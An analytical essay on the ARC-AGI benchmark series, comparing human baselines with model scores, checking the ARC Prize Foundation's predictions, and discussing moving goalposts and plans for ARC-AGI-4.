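They proposed a replacement test in which a system would face about ten unknown worlds and never see the same one twice. It might control a robot building a shelter in a simulation of Mars, make a chemical element on a gas planet in four dimensions, or play a strategy game against people. They would give it no human priors, since these could mislead it in a strange enough world. But nobody could tell whether such a test was hard or broken. If people can't play in a four-dimensional world, there is no human score to compare with a machine's low score. The Foundation's rule that people must solve every game avoids this problem but creates another.

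### Which people score 100%

The Foundation gives humans a score of 100% on the later versions because at least two testers solved each item. This score doesn't measure how an ordinary person does on the whole test.

The best measurement of how ordinary people perform is for ARC-AGI-1. In *H-ARC* (2024), LeGris, Vong and colleagues gave each of 1,729 online workers a few of the 800 public tasks, usually five, chosen at random, with three attempts per task. One of the researchers, Todd Gureckis, is another of the Foundation's outside reviewers. People solved 76.2% of the training tasks on average and 64.2% of the harder evaluation tasks. Under the Foundation's current two-attempt rule, the evaluation figure was 60.2%. Yet 790 of the 800 tasks, almost 99%, were solved by at least one person.

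A third of the people who got evaluation tasks solved every one they tried, and one in six solved none. People took nearly seven minutes per attempt on the evaluation tasks and over four on the training tasks, whereas the Foundation's figure for an average ARC-AGI-1 task is 30 seconds. Drawing large grids by hand must explain some of that difference, but people don't seem to find the test effortless.

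| Version | Figure for people collectively | Estimate for the average person | First model clearly above the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Nearly 99% of public tasks, solved by at least one person | 60% on public evaluation tasks, two attempts | o3-preview, December 2024: 82.8% on the same tasks |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 100%, solved by at least two people | Between half and two-thirds, semi-private | Gemini Deep Think, early 2026: 85% |
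| ARC-AGI-3 | 100%, finished by at least two people | About 48% on public games, by OpenAI's estimate | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: 62.7% or 99.9% on semi-private games, depending on the harness |

The estimate for ARC-AGI-3 comes from the public games and Astra's scores come from the hidden ones, so that row is rougher than the others. On the first two versions, a model passed the average person months before any model approached 100%. During those months, a chart with the human line at 100% still showed models below humans, even though one had already passed the average person. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra passed the average person and approached 100% at the same time when it had its maker's memory features.

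The Foundation can reasonably answer that the 100% figure proves every item can be solved, so a machine's failure can't be blamed on a broken puzzle. The averages probably understate what people can do. Workers in the *H-ARC* study received $10 and a possible $1 bonus, and a quarter of those given evaluation tasks dropped out before the end. LeGris and colleagues allowed for this by giving a range of 56% to 69% for the three-attempt average. The Foundation also defines AGI by what "a human" can learn, without saying that the human has to be average.

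A system that could learn anything that any person can learn would be far more capable than any single person. That is a legitimate target for a machine, but it doesn't fit well with the description "easy for humans", and it compares one model with the combined efforts of a panel. A fairer match for the panel's 100% would be the share of tasks that at least two out of ten different models solve.

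### Small, closed worlds

ARC Prize conceded in September that ARC-AGI-3 has a "tightly bounded scope and format", with fixed rules and goals, and that it does not represent the complexity of the real world. In ordinary work, the goal is often vague, other people change the situation, and no screen shows when the task is complete.

Even so, one of the best-known sceptics, the cognitive psychologist Gary Marcus, was impressed by Astra. In his "Hot take on GPT-6 Astra", published that month and quoted by gleem in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, he wrote that several reports suggested a genuine advance. Marcus had argued for almost a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he felt vindicated that Astra builds and uses them. gleem interprets Marcus as needing to see more. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much follows from Astra working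 out the games.

The case for real generalisation rests partly on how Astra played. ARC Prize also ran it in the PRO-LONG harness, where it could write and run code. In tu93, a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then wrote separate programs to model the combat rules, model the patrols' movements, and compare its predictions with what happened on screen. A good programmer would approach an unfamiliar machine in much the same way, and the method isn't specific to mazes.

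According to Faisal, the Foundation's December results also mentioned work outside the games, including OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge working with Claude. The organisers think both proofs draw on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3: working out goals, planning, remembering and exploring.

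That link is inferred from resemblance, and GPT-5.6 Sol is evidence against it. Sol had solved a longstanding mathematical problem, but even with better memory settings it scored lower on the public ARC-AGI-3 games than OpenAI's estimate for the average person. Perhaps the games require something that mathematics doesn't, such as deciding what to try when every attempt is penalized.

Mathematics is itself a closed world in one important respect, because a proof is either right or wrong. It meets the Foundation's two conditions for reliable automation, since training covers the knowledge it requires and its answers can be checked. Recent successes in mathematics are poor evidence that a model can manage a project or judge whether a new product will sell. ARC scores are no better as evidence, so the objection holds for work of that kind.

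Some evidence suggests that methods developed for ARC are useful elsewhere. Case and Danger adapted their puzzle solver to data that change over time, and it rediscovered known equations from physics, the life sciences and business. Because people had to adapt the solver, the result shows that the method is general, but not that the system can move to a new field by itself.

### How the Foundation's predictions turned out

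A theory of what machines lack should also predict which tasks they will keep failing. The Foundation and its founders have made enough such predictions to check.

| When | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A system as good as a person at ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations (Chollet called this speculative) | Models passed the average person on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 and then failed at simple games |
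| December 2025 | Refinement loops would push AI reasoning further in 2026 | Correct: the leading entries propose, test and revise |
| Before March 2026 | Machines would go on needing more actions than people | Wrong within six months of launch |
| March 2026 | A leading model would saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year | It took just over five months |
| April 2026 | Companies would build the best general ideas from harnesses into their own products | Broadly correct |

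The 2019 prediction matters most for whether the scores measure general intelligence, and it has held up poorly. GPT-5.6 scored far above the average person on ARC-AGI-2, then failed at games that many people can finish in ten minutes. Even allowing for the harness, skill at the grid puzzles did not bring a general ability to learn. The Foundation no longer makes that claim. It warns that a full score proves nothing about AGI, which is a more careful position.

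ARC Prize had expected that even a machine that could solve a game would need to explore much more than a person. This is still true of brute-force programs but not of leading models, which either don't understand a game's mechanics and get nowhere, or understand them and use about as many actions as people. Astra, with its maker's memory features, beat the human baseline on almost every level.

Efficiency was central to Chollet's definition of intelligence, so this result should count for a lot. By the Foundation's own measure, Astra learned these games more efficiently than the typical person who finished them. The remaining doubt is how much Astra already knew. The 2019 formula counts prior knowledge against a system, but the ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't, so a model that had practised on millions of similar games would look like a quick learner. The Foundation built the hidden games to differ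 from the public ones, which makes such practice less likely but doesn't rule it out.

A later result casts doubt on another of its statements. The April paper says that AI reasoning is tied to what a model knows about a field, while human reasoning isn't, and that a key reason models fall short of AGI is their limited ability to cope with new fields. Five months later a model scored 99.9% on 55 games designed to be new. The statement could still hold if the model's training had covered games like these. If it hadn't, the models are less tied to familiar fields than the Foundation thought.

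The Foundation has been good at identifying what current models can't do, but it has tended to underestimate how quickly they would improve. Chollet said after the Astra result that progress had come about twice as fast as he had anticipated.

### Moving goalposts and the next test

Critics can fairly say that the designers arranged the low scores at the start of each version. For ARC-AGI-2 they left out tasks that earlier programs had solved, and for ARC-AGI-3 they chose exploration and unstated goals, which they believed AI handled badly. A score near zero at launch therefore shows mainly that they succeeded in choosing tasks AI couldn't yet do. People have still read such scores as discoveries about AI in general. In July 2026 The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called Sol's 7.8% scandalous and attributed it to the kind of fluid intelligence that AI struggles with. By early September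 OpenAI's next model had almost a full score.

The Foundation thinks it is proper to build tests this way because the gap between AI and people, by definition, keeps changing. A test meant to find what people can still do and machines can't has to target machines' weaknesses, and a test that every model passes can't reveal them. The Foundation also said, before anyone saturated ARC-AGI-3, that doing so wouldn't prove AGI, so it hasn't broken a promise. The practice is a sound way to choose research problems.

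An ARC score is misleading as a measure of how far AI as a whole is from human ability, because the benchmarks exclude tasks that machines can do and people can't. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would not raise an AI's score, and a chart of the series can show people ahead of AI or level with it, but never behind.

How long machines take to close the gap with people is more informative than the gap's size, because the designers can't arrange it. It took about five years for a model to pass the average person on ARC-AGI-1, about a year on ARC-AGI-2 and about five months on ARC-AGI-3. The studio spent longer building the games than the leading models took to master them. If machines were approaching general intelligence, the Foundation would find it increasingly hard to invent tasks that people can do and machines can't, and this is roughly what has happened. Another cause of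 the shorter gaps is that companies now aim at the tests. The Decoder reported that laboratories were tuning their systems to ARC's specific logic, and Pfister and Jud had already invoked Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Both causes probably contribute, but the durations alone don't show how much each one does.

The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it is aimed at the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. The December results explain the choice. The organisers think leading models can now work exhaustively through open problems once they are stated formally, which leaves the earlier step of coming up with the idea or finding the right way to state the problem. In January 2025, Pfister and Jud said something similar was missing from ARC. In September ARC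 Prize also said it was considering how to test recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself or its successors.

Invention will be difficult to test under the Foundation's usual rules. The Foundation has kept a game only if at least two of about ten members of the public could finish it, usually within 20 minutes, and few people come up with a new idea on demand in that time. Making the tasks small enough for most people to solve would keep the test "easy for humans", but the tasks may then not need much invention.

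Marking is also a problem. The grid puzzles and games are marked exactly and automatically, so their scores are easy to produce and hard to dispute. But the Foundation itself says that exact marking lets companies generate similar tasks and train on them. A test of open-ended invention would have to accept many answers, and somebody would have to judge which of them were new and good.
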